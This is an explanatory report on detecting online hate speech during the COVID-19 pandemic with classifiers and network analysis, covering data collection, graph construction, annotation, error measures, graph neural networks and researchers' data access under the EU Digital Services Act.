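# Detecting Online Hate Speech with Network Analysis: The COVID-19 Studies and Continuous Monitoring Platforms

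## Hate speech in the pandemic and what network analysis adds

Online hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. Researchers look for it with classifiers, programs that score each post for how likely it is to be hate speech. Network analysis adds information about the links between accounts: who shares whose posts, who replies to whom and who follows whom. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups combined the two to find out where hate speech formed, which accounts spread it and how it moved between platforms. Charities, governments and police forces now use similar methods, or parts of them, to monitor social media continuously.

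### The rise in early 2020

Tahmasbi, Schild and colleagues (2020), in *Go eat a bat, Chang!*, tracked how often eight anti-Chinese slurs appeared in about 222 million English tweets and 16.8 million posts from the Politically Incorrect board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, between 28 October 2019 and 22 March 2020. Use of the slurs peaked on both platforms around 23 January, when the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, and again around 16 March, when US President Donald Trump wrote of the "Chinese Virus" on Twitter. At these peaks, a single slur appeared in more than 1% of all posts on the 4chan board. The timing alone does not show how much of the rise either event caused. He, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Racism is a Virus*, also found a jump in anti-Asian hate between 16 and 19 March by using a classifier on the tweets in their COVID-HATE dataset, so the second peak does not depend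 on the choice of slurs.

*On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online* (2022), which covers Reddit and the same 4chan board from 2016 to 2021, shows a steady stream of anti-Chinese hate before COVID-19, sustained mostly by political events. The pandemic then greatly increased it. Detecting such a rise requires data from before the crisis.

Two counts of offline hate incidents in 2020 differ by a factor of more than sixteen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2020 FBI Hate Crimes Statistics* gives 279 anti-Asian hate crime incidents in the United States that year, 77% more than in 2019. Police agencies report to the FBI voluntarily, and about a fifth of them sent no data. Stop AAPI Hate's *National Report (Through December 31, 2021)* (2022) gives 4,632 hate acts between 19 March and the end of 2020. The organisation collects reports directly from Asian Americans and Pacific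 Islanders, and has since changed its method. Most of the gap probably arises because the FBI counts criminal offences, while 63% of the acts reported to Stop AAPI Hate in 2020 and 2021 were verbal harassment.

Hate speech had different targets in other countries. In India, reports at the end of March 2020 linked a sudden spread of the virus to a gathering in Delhi of Tablighi Jamaat, an Islamic missionary movement, and hashtags such as #coronajihad followed. In *A Virus Has No Religion*, Chandra, Reddy and colleagues (2021) ran a classifier over 410,990 tweets about Muslims and the pandemic from February to May 2020. Hateful tweets peaked on 31 March and 1 April, one of the few times in those months when they outnumbered the rest. In May the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of a "tsunami of hate and xenophobia" and, according to CBS News' *UN chief says pandemic spurring "tsunami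 of hate"*, also named antisemitic conspiracy theories and the vilification of migrants and refugees. Uyheng and Carley (2021) found in *Characterizing network dynamics of online hate communities around the COVID-19 pandemic* that the targets in the Philippines were mainly political.

### Hate speech, offensive speech and counterspeech

Whether abuse of politicians counts as hate speech depends on the definition, and no definition is generally accepted. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad one: communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor". According to the same page, international human rights law has no universal definition. Researchers also use different definitions. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings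 (2025) reviewed 135 datasets built for detecting hate speech and related abuse. The makers of 71 borrowed a definition, those of 41 wrote their own, and those of 23 reported none. Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition is possible, and ask dataset makers to write down their own assumptions instead. Owners of monitoring systems could reasonably be asked to do the same.

Most of this research distinguishes hate speech from offensive speech, which is rude or profane but does not attack anyone for belonging to a group. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022. Their examples include "Venezuelans are useless" as a hateful tweet and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as a merely offensive one.

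They took the split between hate speech and offensive language from earlier work, including *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from a public list of hate words and paid crowd workers to sort 24,802 of the resulting tweets. The workers judged 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be only offensive, so a search by word list returns mostly tweets that are offensive but not hateful. The workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as merely offensive. A classifier trained on these labels, as Uyheng and Carley's was, will probably score sexist abuse too low.

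Definitions of hate speech differ on whether political groups count as targets. Tonneau and colleagues include them ("Greens are vermin" is another of their examples of hate speech), and political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate speech in their German sample. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, protects people on grounds such as race, religion, caste and serious disease, but not political affiliation. Switching from the first definition to the second would exclude most of the hate speech in the German sample.

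Criticism of a country is another disputed case. For He and colleagues, "China let the pandemic get out of hand" is criticism, but saying that it is "just like the Chinese" to do so is hate, because it presents a failing as a trait of a people. However, their definition also allows the target to be a country or an organisation, and it includes hostile blame for causing or hiding the virus. Meta's policy protects people but not concepts or institutions. An abusive tweet about the Chinese government could therefore count as hate speech in their dataset and be acceptable on Facebook.

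Definitions also change over time. Meta used to forbid claims that a protected group had the coronavirus, was spreading it or was responsible for its existence. The current policy no longer contains that clause. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, reports that Meta rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025. The speaker and the intention matter too. Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves, or quote in order to condemn, if the intention is clear, but software often cannot detect that intention. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate three reclaimed slurs, reports that the models performed worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

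Counterspeech means posts that condemn hate speech or defend the people it targets. A typical case in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) answers the claim that Muslims invented the slave trade by pointing out that slavery is far older than Islam. According to *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), the most common definition is non-aggressive feedback that relies on evidence and argument. Some researchers add that it must be a reply to a hateful post. He and colleagues require only that the condemnation or support be explicit, so the post need not be calm or a reply. In one of their examples, the writer swears while explaining why "KungFlu" is racist, and a program that looks for bad words could easily mistake the post for hate speech.

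People disagree about single posts even after training. He and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 68% of the tweets. In HateDay, all three annotators agreed on 93.4%, but those tweets were a random sample, and fewer than 2% were hateful in each language or country. He and colleagues had deliberately picked more tweets with hateful and counterspeech terms, which are harder to label.

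### What a graph adds

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In this field a node is usually an account (sometimes a group, such as a Facebook page or a Telegram channel) and an edge is a retweet, a reply, a follow or a hyperlink. An edge can have a direction, such as from the replying account to the account receiving the reply, and a weight, such as the number of replies.

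Take eight invented accounts. An edge joins two of them if either has retweeted the other, and over two weeks they post the following.

| Account | Edges to | Hateful posts, week 1 | Hateful posts, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cleo, Dan | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Ana, Cleo, Dan | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | Ana, Ben, Dan | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Eva | 0 | 1 |
| Eva | Dan, Finn, Gita, Hugo | 0 | 0 |
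| Finn | Eva, Gita, Hugo | 1 | 0 |
| Gita | Eva, Finn, Hugo | 0 | 0 |
| Hugo | Eva, Finn, Gita | 1 | 0 |

The graph has 13 edges, and six of them lie among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. If the edges were shuffled at random without changing how many each account has, only about three would fall there. This surplus over chance makes the four a cluster, and Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo form another for the same reason. Clustering algorithms search for a division of the graph that makes the surplus large.

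Suppose the hateful posts have the same wording in both weeks. Someone who reads them one at a time finds four each week and reports no change. The graph shows that they came from both clusters in week 1 and from every member of one cluster in week 2. It also shows that the only edge between the clusters connects Dan and Eva, so a chain of retweets from one side to the other has to pass through them. Uyheng and Carley saw a pattern of this sort in real data, where average hate scores held fairly steady while hateful communities grew more organised in March 2020.

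In a larger study, *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2022) collected almost 13 million tweets, practically everything on Slovenian Twitter from 2018 to 2020. They scored the original tweets with a classifier and built a network from the retweets. About 60% of the "unacceptable" tweets came from a single right-leaning cluster of only moderate size, a pattern that reading tweets separately would not have revealed. Their labels need careful interpretation, though, because "unacceptable" includes vulgar posts aimed at nobody. It covers 21% of the original tweets, whereas Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in an average of 0.7% of tweets. Evkoski and colleagues' "offensive" label includes contempt and dehumanisation, much of which Davidson and colleagues would label as hate.

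A graph alone does not show why hateful accounts cluster, because different causes can produce the same edges. The users may have found one another because they already agreed, which sociologists call homophily, or one of them may have changed how the others post, which is contagion.

### Four measures of a classifier's errors

In practice, a classifier would produce the ones and zeros in the table of accounts, and classifiers make mistakes. The operator chooses a threshold, a score above which the system flags a post as hate speech. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts with this result, where "harmless" means any post that is not hate speech, even if it is offensive.

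| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hate speech, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of all hate speech that the system flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. People often confuse this rate with precision, but the same 90 posts make up 60% of all flagged posts.

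In the invented example, accuracy, the share of posts classified correctly, is 87%. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, which is why Evkoski and colleagues warn against using accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Averages over classes can also mislead. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for hate speech the figures were 0.44 and 0.61, close to those in the invented example.

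Precision also falls when hate speech is rarer, even if the classifier is just as good. At a prevalence of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give 6 correct flags and 99 wrong ones per 1,000 posts. Offensive posts lower precision further because they resemble hate speech and are far more common. In the HateDay sample, they ranged from 2.5 times as common as hate speech in French to 19 times in Portuguese. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) identifies offensive posts as the main cause of low precision. They made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. Raising the threshold usually improves precision somewhat but lowers recall. In the same study, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a team that read only those would miss the other half.

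### Studies and monitoring platforms

The COVID-19 projects of Tahmasbi, He, Chandra, Uyheng and their colleagues were studies of stored posts from fixed periods. Uyheng and Carley's study, for example, covers 5 March to 19 May 2020. A monitoring platform continuously collects posts as they appear, scores them and reports trends to its users. It may also alert them when a measure rises above its usual range. The dashboard of HateLab, a research centre at Cardiff University, is one such platform.

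Researchers studying past data have hindsight that live monitoring lacks. Chandra and colleagues ran an algorithm over all four months of their data to find the dates when the pattern of hateful tweets shifted, then looked for news within a ten-day window around each date. Someone monitoring the tweets live on 31 March would have seen only the rise, and would have had to guess whether it was the start of a wave or one bad day.

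The language of hate speech also changes. Tahmasbi and colleagues found that "kungflu" emerged on 4chan only after January 2020, so a keyword list from the previous autumn would have missed it. Labelling new data takes time too. The annotation for He and colleagues took six weeks, and the two peaks in anti-Chinese slurs were less than eight weeks apart. Mistakes are also more serious in a monitor than in a published study, because they can lead moderators or police officers to act against people who did nothing wrong.

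Each step in building a monitor uses the output of the one before. The builder chooses which posts to collect, makes a graph from them, and scores the posts and accounts. The scored graph can then be used to look for hateful clusters as they form, measure how hate spreads between accounts, and follow it onto other platforms. Once the system is running day to day, its operators must find out how often its alerts are wrong. Whoever receives an alert must decide whether to make a preventive intervention, a step taken before the feared harm occurs, such as counterspeech, content review or extra policing, and check that it would be legal and fair.

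## Collecting posts and building the graph

A monitoring platform can find hate speech only in the posts its builder collects, however good its classifier is. The builder also decides which interactions count as edges in the graph and how far back to look, and these choices can change which clusters appear in the same conversation.

### How to find the posts

In 2020 researchers collected tweets through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data. Uyheng and Carley requested tweets with a general hashtag for each country, #COVID19PH for the Philippines and #COVID19US for the United States. Over 75 days they gathered 15 million tweets from 1 million users for the Philippines, but only 12 million tweets from 1.6 million users for the United States, which has three times the population. They suggest that Americans may not mention their country when discussing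 the pandemic, or may name their state or city instead. If so, #COVID19US over-represents people who treated the pandemic as a national issue, and perhaps people who were angry with national politicians.

Both hateful and harmless posts can use such a hashtag, so searching for it does little to raise the share of hateful posts collected. Searching for a list of slurs raises that share a lot. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 posts a month, users switch to a new coded insult in the second month.

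| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hateful posts | 700 | 1,000 |
| Posts with a slur on the list | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Hateful posts with a slur on the list | 400 | 250 |

A monitor that collects only posts with listed slurs would measure the share of hateful posts in the first month as 20%, when the true share was 0.7%. In the second month, it would show hateful posts falling from 400 to 250, when they had risen from 700 to 1,000.

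The COVID-HATE data show an inflation of similar size. Bing He and colleagues searched for 42 terms: five names for the virus, 29 terms that suggested anti-Asian hate and eight counterspeech hashtags. Their classifier labelled 0.64% of the resulting 206 million tweets as hateful. Their hand-labelled sample was weighted towards the hate and counterspeech terms to get enough examples for training. Of the 2,290 tweets in it on which the annotators agreed, 429 (19%) were hateful. The weighting is sensible for training, but 19% would overstate the prevalence of hate in the full collection by a factor of about thirty.

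Listed terms are also a poor guide to which posts are hateful. He et al. trained one classifier only on how often each of the 42 terms appeared in a tweet, and it found 0.2% of the hateful tweets. A classifier that used the whole text found 76%. People add popular hashtags to gain attention, and the annotators labelled as neutral a news tweet about White House funding that ends in #wuhanvirus.

He and colleagues fixed their list in March 2020, and they note that the data still show spikes in hate up to a year later. The spikes suggest that the listed terms stayed in use, but they don't show how much hate used other words. The list's five names for the virus partly address this problem, because a tweet with a new slur is still collected if it also mentions "covid". A monitor that runs for years needs such general terms and a list that someone updates. He and colleagues expanded theirs once,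 at the start, by adding hashtags that appeared alongside the known ones. Operators should record the date of every addition, because a new term raises the counts even if people's behaviour hasn't changed.

Evkoski and colleagues collected tweets by language instead of by topic. Their tool, TweetCaT, repeatedly searched Twitter for frequent words unique to Slovenian, downloaded the timelines of the accounts it found, and kept following those that posted mostly in Slovenian. Researchers can use such a collection to measure hate speech as a share of all posts, and it includes new insults that no one knew to search for. The method is practical because Slovenian is a small language. Three years of tweets came to 13 million, fewer than one Philippine hashtag produced in 75 days. The method leaves out Slovenians who tweet mostly in English.

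A random sample of posts, like the one Tonneau and colleagues labelled for HateDay, is the best way to measure prevalence but a bad basis for a graph. If a builder keeps one post in a hundred, a chain of two retweets connecting three accounts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being captured in full. Builders who cannot collect everything get a better graph by sampling accounts and keeping all of their posts.

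### What an edge means

Evkoski and colleagues consider retweets the most useful sign of a social tie, because people retweet what they find interesting or agreeable. A reply can be friendly, but it can also be an attack or an answer to one. Choosing retweets or replies as the graph's edges can change the clusters completely. In the following ten invented interactions, Ivy, Jon and Kay post hate speech, and Leo, Mia and Ned argue against them.

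| Account | Retweets | Replies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy | – | Leo |
| Jon | Ivy | Mia |
| Kay | Ivy | Ned |
| Leo | – | Ivy |
| Mia | Leo | Jon |
| Ned | Leo | Kay |

The four retweets form a graph with two separate clusters, one of Ivy, Jon and Kay and the other of Leo, Mia and Ned. A monitor would find that everyone in one cluster posts hate and nobody in the other does.

If the six replies are added and every interaction has the same weight, the two old clusters contain four of the ten interactions, fewer than the five expected by chance, so they no longer count as clusters. The best division is now into three arguing pairs, Ivy and Leo, Jon and Mia, and Kay and Ned. These pairs contain six interactions, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. Each pair has one hateful account and one opponent, so all three clusters have the same average and the monitor finds no hateful cluster.

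Uyheng and Carley built their graphs in the second way, by adding up retweets, replies, mentions and quotes, so their clusters group people who interact, whether or not they agree. Retweets may well outnumber arguments in real data, which would make the effect weaker than in the example. A graph of replies is also better for some purposes, such as noticing that many accounts have begun to attack the same person. Someone with both kinds of data can keep them as separate graphs and compare the clusters.

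The direction of an edge needs the same care because studies define it differently. Evkoski and colleagues draw a retweet edge from the author to the retweeter, following the content, while Uyheng and Carley draw edges from the person who acts to the person addressed. An account with many outgoing edges is therefore influential in the first graph but only active in the second.

He and colleagues had left retweets out of their data, so they built their graph from follows, which show who could have seen a post but not who did. They downloaded the followers and followed accounts of 489,011 randomly chosen users. The resulting graph has almost 128 million nodes and 911 million edges, but the researchers looked up the links of only 0.4% of the nodes. The other accounts are included because they follow a chosen user or are followed by one, and the links among them are missing. Twitter also returned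 no more than the latest 5,000 followers and 5,000 followed accounts per user, which leaves out most of the audience of a popular account.

He and colleagues found that hateful users and counterspeakers engaged with each other extensively, whereas Evkoski and colleagues found barely any links between left-leaning and right-leaning clusters. The studies cover different countries and topics, but the type of edge may also explain part of the contrast, because people follow and reply to opponents more readily than they retweet them.

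Hyperlinks, unlike retweets and follows, can connect groups on different platforms, and researchers have used them to map hateful groups across six platforms. Zahrah (2023), in *Investigating the Cross-Platform Behaviours of Online Hate Groups*, compared the web addresses that users shared during the pandemic on Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Shared addresses are weaker evidence of a tie than a link from one group to another. Two groups that both post a newspaper article may have nothing else in common, and one of them may be mocking it. Researchers can reduce this problem by ignoring the most popular websites, but this also removes some real connections.

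### How much time each graph covers

Uyheng and Carley built a new graph for each of their 75 days. Evkoski and colleagues built each graph from 24 weeks of retweets and moved the window forward one week at a time, which produced 133 overlapping graphs. They also gave older retweets less weight, with a half-life of four weeks. A retweet that is *a* weeks old has the weight 2^(−*a*/4), which falls to 1/64 at 24 weeks.

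The fading keeps the graph steady but makes it slow to reflect changes. If people retweet at a constant rate, the latest day supplies about 2.5% of the total weight and the latest week about 16%. If everyone had changed whom they retweet on 16 March 2020, when anti-Chinese slurs peaked for the second time, the new pattern would not have made up half of the weight until about 12 April. A burst of retweeting after the change would have shortened the delay. A graph built from each day's retweets alone would have fully reflected the change on 17 March.

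Daily graphs need a lot of data, however. The Philippine hashtag brought in about 200,000 tweets a day. Slovenian Twitter had about 4,200 retweets a day among 18,821 accounts, so the average account retweeted less than once every four days. A daily graph of Slovenia would leave out most of the network, and its clusters would change from day to day because different people were online. Evkoski and colleagues report that with their long window the clusters changed little from week to week. They had to pick five dates far apart to see clear differences.

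Some of the change in clusters between two graphs comes from the clustering algorithm. The standard algorithm, Louvain, can divide the same graph differently each time it runs. Evkoski and colleagues therefore ran it 100 times on every graph and kept accounts together only if they shared a cluster in at least 90 runs. Uyheng and Carley used Leiden, a newer algorithm that guarantees each cluster is well connected but not that two runs agree. An operator can measure this variation by clustering one day's graph repeatedly, and should ignore any change between days that is no larger than the change between runs.

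A monitoring platform can also build graphs over two time windows, a long one to identify which communities exist and a short one to see what they did the previous day. The operator then has to explain differences between the two graphs, such as a cluster that appears only in the daily graph and may be a new community or a one-day quarrel.

### What researchers can still collect

Most of this depended on access that has since become much harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X now charges $0.005 for each post a customer reads, according to *X API Pay Per Use* (Akdogan, 2026), a blog post from a company that also sells tweets.

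The legal alternative is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 40(12), researchers can apply for data that is already public, and the platform decides on each application (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Under Article 40(4), they can apply for internal data, and public authorities vet the applicants. For public data, guidance from the European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks. The Act concerns risks in the EU, which rules out some of the 2020 study designs.

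| 2020 design on Twitter | Tweets | Price at $0.005 each | Free access under Article 40(12)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyheng and Carley: two hashtags | 27 million | $135,000 | Unlikely, as the study concerns the US and the Philippines |
| He and colleagues: 42 terms | 206 million | $1.03 million | Only for a version about risks in the EU |
| Evkoski and colleagues: all Slovenian tweets | 13 million | $65,000 | Yes, in principle |

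These prices are minimums because they leave out the follow graph that He and colleagues used. They also leave out the timelines that a tool like TweetCaT has to read from accounts it then rejects.

The last row includes "in principle" because X has turned most applicants away. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access, it found that the company accepted only 4.7% of requests. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues describe how Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, went to court after X refused it data for a study of the Hungarian election. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give access without quotas until 30 June. The judges held that researchers can enforce their right to access themselves, and that organisations can count as researchers. They found the request proportionate partly because it covered a fixed six months,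 so a monitoring project with no end date may have a harder case.

X has since promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape public data (copy it from the site automatically), according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). It has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support the attempt to have the fine overturned.

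Meta and TikTok offer research tools, the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, but both return only part of what users see. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one automated account on Instagram and one on TikTok around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended, then searched for them with the research tools. In a later article, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report that Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. This share might differ for accounts with other interests, and both companies have changed their rules several times since. The Commission has also preliminarily found both companies in breach of Article 40(12).

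Deletion is the worst of the gaps for hate speech. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Platforms are more likely to remove hateful posts than most others, so data collected later will undercount them. This affects part of COVID-HATE, because He and colleagues collected tweets live from 28 March 2020 but used Twitter's search for earlier ones. Their first-wave figures therefore omit tweets that had already disappeared. Live collection no longer fully solves the problem on Meta and TikTok, because posts can take up to four days to reach the research tools, which would also delay daily graphs.

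Hyperlink graphs are hard to build from Meta's data because Meta replaces the identifiers of posts and accounts with its own codes, and researchers cannot look up a post in the Content Library by its web address. If a Telegram channel links to a Facebook post, researchers have to find that post in the library by its content, as Bekavac and Mayer did for Instagram with a mixture of software and manual checks. The limit of about 1,000 requests a week makes this slow. TikTok keeps its original video identifiers, so matching is straightforward. But non-academic researchers must work inside TikTok's own computing environment, where, according to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), they can obtain only aggregated results on up to 100,000 items, and TikTok can watch what they do.

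Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that Article 40 applies only to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 25 so far. Telegram has reported fewer in the past, but its public channels are among the easier sources to collect because programs can read them through its ordinary API. Forwarded messages usually name the channel they came from, so researchers can use them to draw edges between channels. Private groups are not accessible.

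Police forces and commercial monitoring companies do not meet the conditions of Article 40, so they will normally have to buy data. Bekavac and Palmieri describe a market where companies can buy the social media data that researchers struggle to get. A charity that does research has a better claim to access, as the Berlin case shows.

The route to internal data, such as records of what a platform removed, is new and slow. The Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A regulator has 80 working days (16 weeks) to turn an application into a formal request to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.

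## Scoring posts and accounts for hate

Once a monitor has posts and a graph, it scores each post, and usually each account, for hate. The scores come from a classifier trained to reproduce labels given by people, so the quality of the labels limits the quality of the scores and any analysis that uses them.

### Labelling the examples

He and colleagues gave the same 3,255 tweets to two trained undergraduates, one of Chinese and one of Indian descent, who sorted them into hate, counterspeech and neutral. Some of their 68% agreement is luck. Two people who each called a random 10% of tweets hateful would agree on 82% of them, because both would leave most tweets unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

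kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The students reached 0.448 for hate and 0.590 for counterspeech, which He and colleagues describe as moderate and typical of hate speech labelling.

He and colleagues then discarded every tweet the annotators disagreed on, as well as 110 tweets that attacked groups other than Asians. This left 429 hateful tweets, 517 with counterspeech and 1,344 neutral ones. Discarding tweets gave the classifier cleaner examples but also made the test easier, because the test tweets came from the same set of 2,290. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the tweets, testing on the remaining fifth and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test.

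### From words to a score

To use a classifier, the builder has to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, called features. He et al. tried three ways of doing this and trained a small neural network on each. They report precision, recall and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Features | Precision for hate | Recall for hate | F1 |
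|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of the 42 search terms | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 90 measures of style, vocabulary and metadata | 0.541 | 0.233 | 0.323 |
| BERT | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.762 |

BERT is a language model that Google trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. It represents each word with numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "virus" gets different numbers in "racism is a virus" and "Chinese virus". The network on top of BERT converts the numbers for a whole tweet into a score for each of the three labels. During training, a program compares these scores with the annotators' labels and adjusts the weights in both parts until the right label tends to score highest. Combining all three sets of features worked no better than BERT alone.

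In the full collection, the BERT classifier labelled 1,337,116 tweets as hate and 1,154,289 as counterspeech. The paper's introduction gives 1,227,116 hate tweets, but only the higher figure is consistent with the total in its table. The test scores do not show how many of the 1.34 million tweets are really hateful, because hate was far more common in the labelled sample than in the full collection.

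Other annotators might also have labelled the sample differently. For *Asian hate speech detection on Twitter during COVID-19*, Toliyat, Levitan and colleagues (2022) had four Asian and Asian American students relabel 1,901 of the tweets, then took the majority of the four new labels and the original one. This gave 742 hateful tweets, whereas He and colleagues had found 429 in the larger set. The definition probably explains much of the difference, since Toliyat and colleagues count profanity and offensive language towards Asians as hate. Relabelling could therefore raise a monitor's count of hate by more than 70% even if people posted the same things.

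BERT's F1 was 0.71 on the original labels and 0.74 on the new ones. It rose to 0.85 after Toliyat and colleagues removed 11% of the tweets, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. They seem to have removed such tweets from the test set as well, so part of this last gain probably comes from an easier test.

Logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each word or feature a weight and adds the weights up, had an F1 of 0.72 on the original labels, about the same as BERT. An operator can use the weights to see which words caused a flag, which is much harder with BERT. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares 38 models, from naive Bayes, which treats words as independent clues, to transformers, the family that includes BERT.

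Larger language models need no training examples. An operator can write a definition of hate speech and ask the model to apply it to each post. Changing the definition then takes minutes instead of weeks of annotation, but someone still has to label a sample of posts to measure how accurately the model applies it.

### From posts to accounts

He and colleagues counted users as hateful if the classifier had labelled at least one of their tweets as hate and none as counterspeech. By this rule, 697,098 of the 23.9 million users (2.9%) were hateful. Another 0.39% had posted both hate and counterspeech and formed a separate category.

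A rule that labels an account hateful after one flagged post is more likely to mislabel active users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless tweet in 200, and its errors are independent. Someone who posts five harmless tweets has a 2.5% chance of at least one wrong flag, while someone who posts 100 has a 39% chance. Scoring accounts by the share of their posts that are flagged removes this problem, but a person who posts one violent threat among a thousand comments on football would get a very low score.

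Annotators can also label accounts directly. In *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018), annotators judged 4,972 accounts by their entire profiles and found 544 hateful. A classifier trained on such labels can use an account's posts, activity and neighbours in the graph as features.

### One layer of a graph neural network

A graph neural network computes an account's score from its own features and those of its neighbours. Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues (2019), in *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a common type, in which each layer calculates

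*h*ᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*W* / √(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ) )

Here *h*ⱼ lists the features of account *j*, and the sum runs over account *i* and all its neighbours. *d* is an account's number of neighbours plus one, and dividing by the square root keeps accounts with thousands of edges from outweighing the rest. *W* is a table of weights learned in training. σ is usually a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero.

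In an invented example with three accounts, an edge means that one account follows the other. Each account has a single feature, the average hate score that a text classifier gave its posts, and *W* is 1. Olga has two neighbours, so her *d* is 3. Pete and Rosa have one neighbour each, so their *d* is 2.

| Account | Edges to | Text score | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | Pete, Rosa | 0.9 | 0.9/3 + 0.4/√6 + 0.3/√6 | 0.59 |
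| Pete | Olga | 0.4 | 0.4/2 + 0.9/√6 | 0.57 |
| Rosa | Olga | 0.3 | 0.3/2 + 0.9/√6 | 0.52 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the text scores flag only Olga, and the new scores flag all three. If Pete uses a coded insult that the text classifier barely recognises, the graph has helped to catch a hateful account that the classifier missed. But if Rosa also studies extremists, follows Olga for work and quotes slurs to condemn them, the graph has led to an innocent person being flagged for the same reason as Pete.

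Olga's own score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.59, even though she posts the most hate. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar dilution in real data. Their graph network alone found 65% of racist tweets, compared with 71% for a plain text classifier, because the people who posted racist tweets had also posted other things. The best results came from a text classifier given both the tweet's words and its author's features from the graph network.

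Adding a second layer repeats the calculation with the new scores. Rosa's score then affects Pete's through Olga, although no edge connects Rosa and Pete. Mishra and colleagues used two layers and found that more layers did not help.

A continuous monitor should be able to score accounts that join after the network is trained. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) uses GraphSAGE for this reason. Training GraphSAGE produces a general rule for combining neighbours' features, which also works for new accounts. The older method node2vec describes only an account's position in the graph, and the operator has to recalculate the features of the whole graph whenever someone joins.

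Many "graph-based" detectors don't use social ties, so buyers should ask what the nodes and edges are. The graph in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) consists of five categories of target, such as religion and gender. One of the models in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* uses a graph that links words. In *DeTox-Fed* (2026), which looks for toxic conversations on the decentralised networks Mastodon and Pleroma, each node is a whole conversation.

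### Whether the graph improves the scores

Mishra and colleagues tested their method on 16,202 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The average F1 over the three labels rose from 0.788 with the text classifier to 0.854 when they added features from the graph network. Most of the gain came from knowing an author's position in the graph, since adding node2vec alone raised F1 to 0.842. However, all 1,939 racist tweets came from just five users, and the researchers split the tweets randomly between training and test sets. A model could do well on such a test by recognising those five users, which would not help it detect racist tweets from anyone else.

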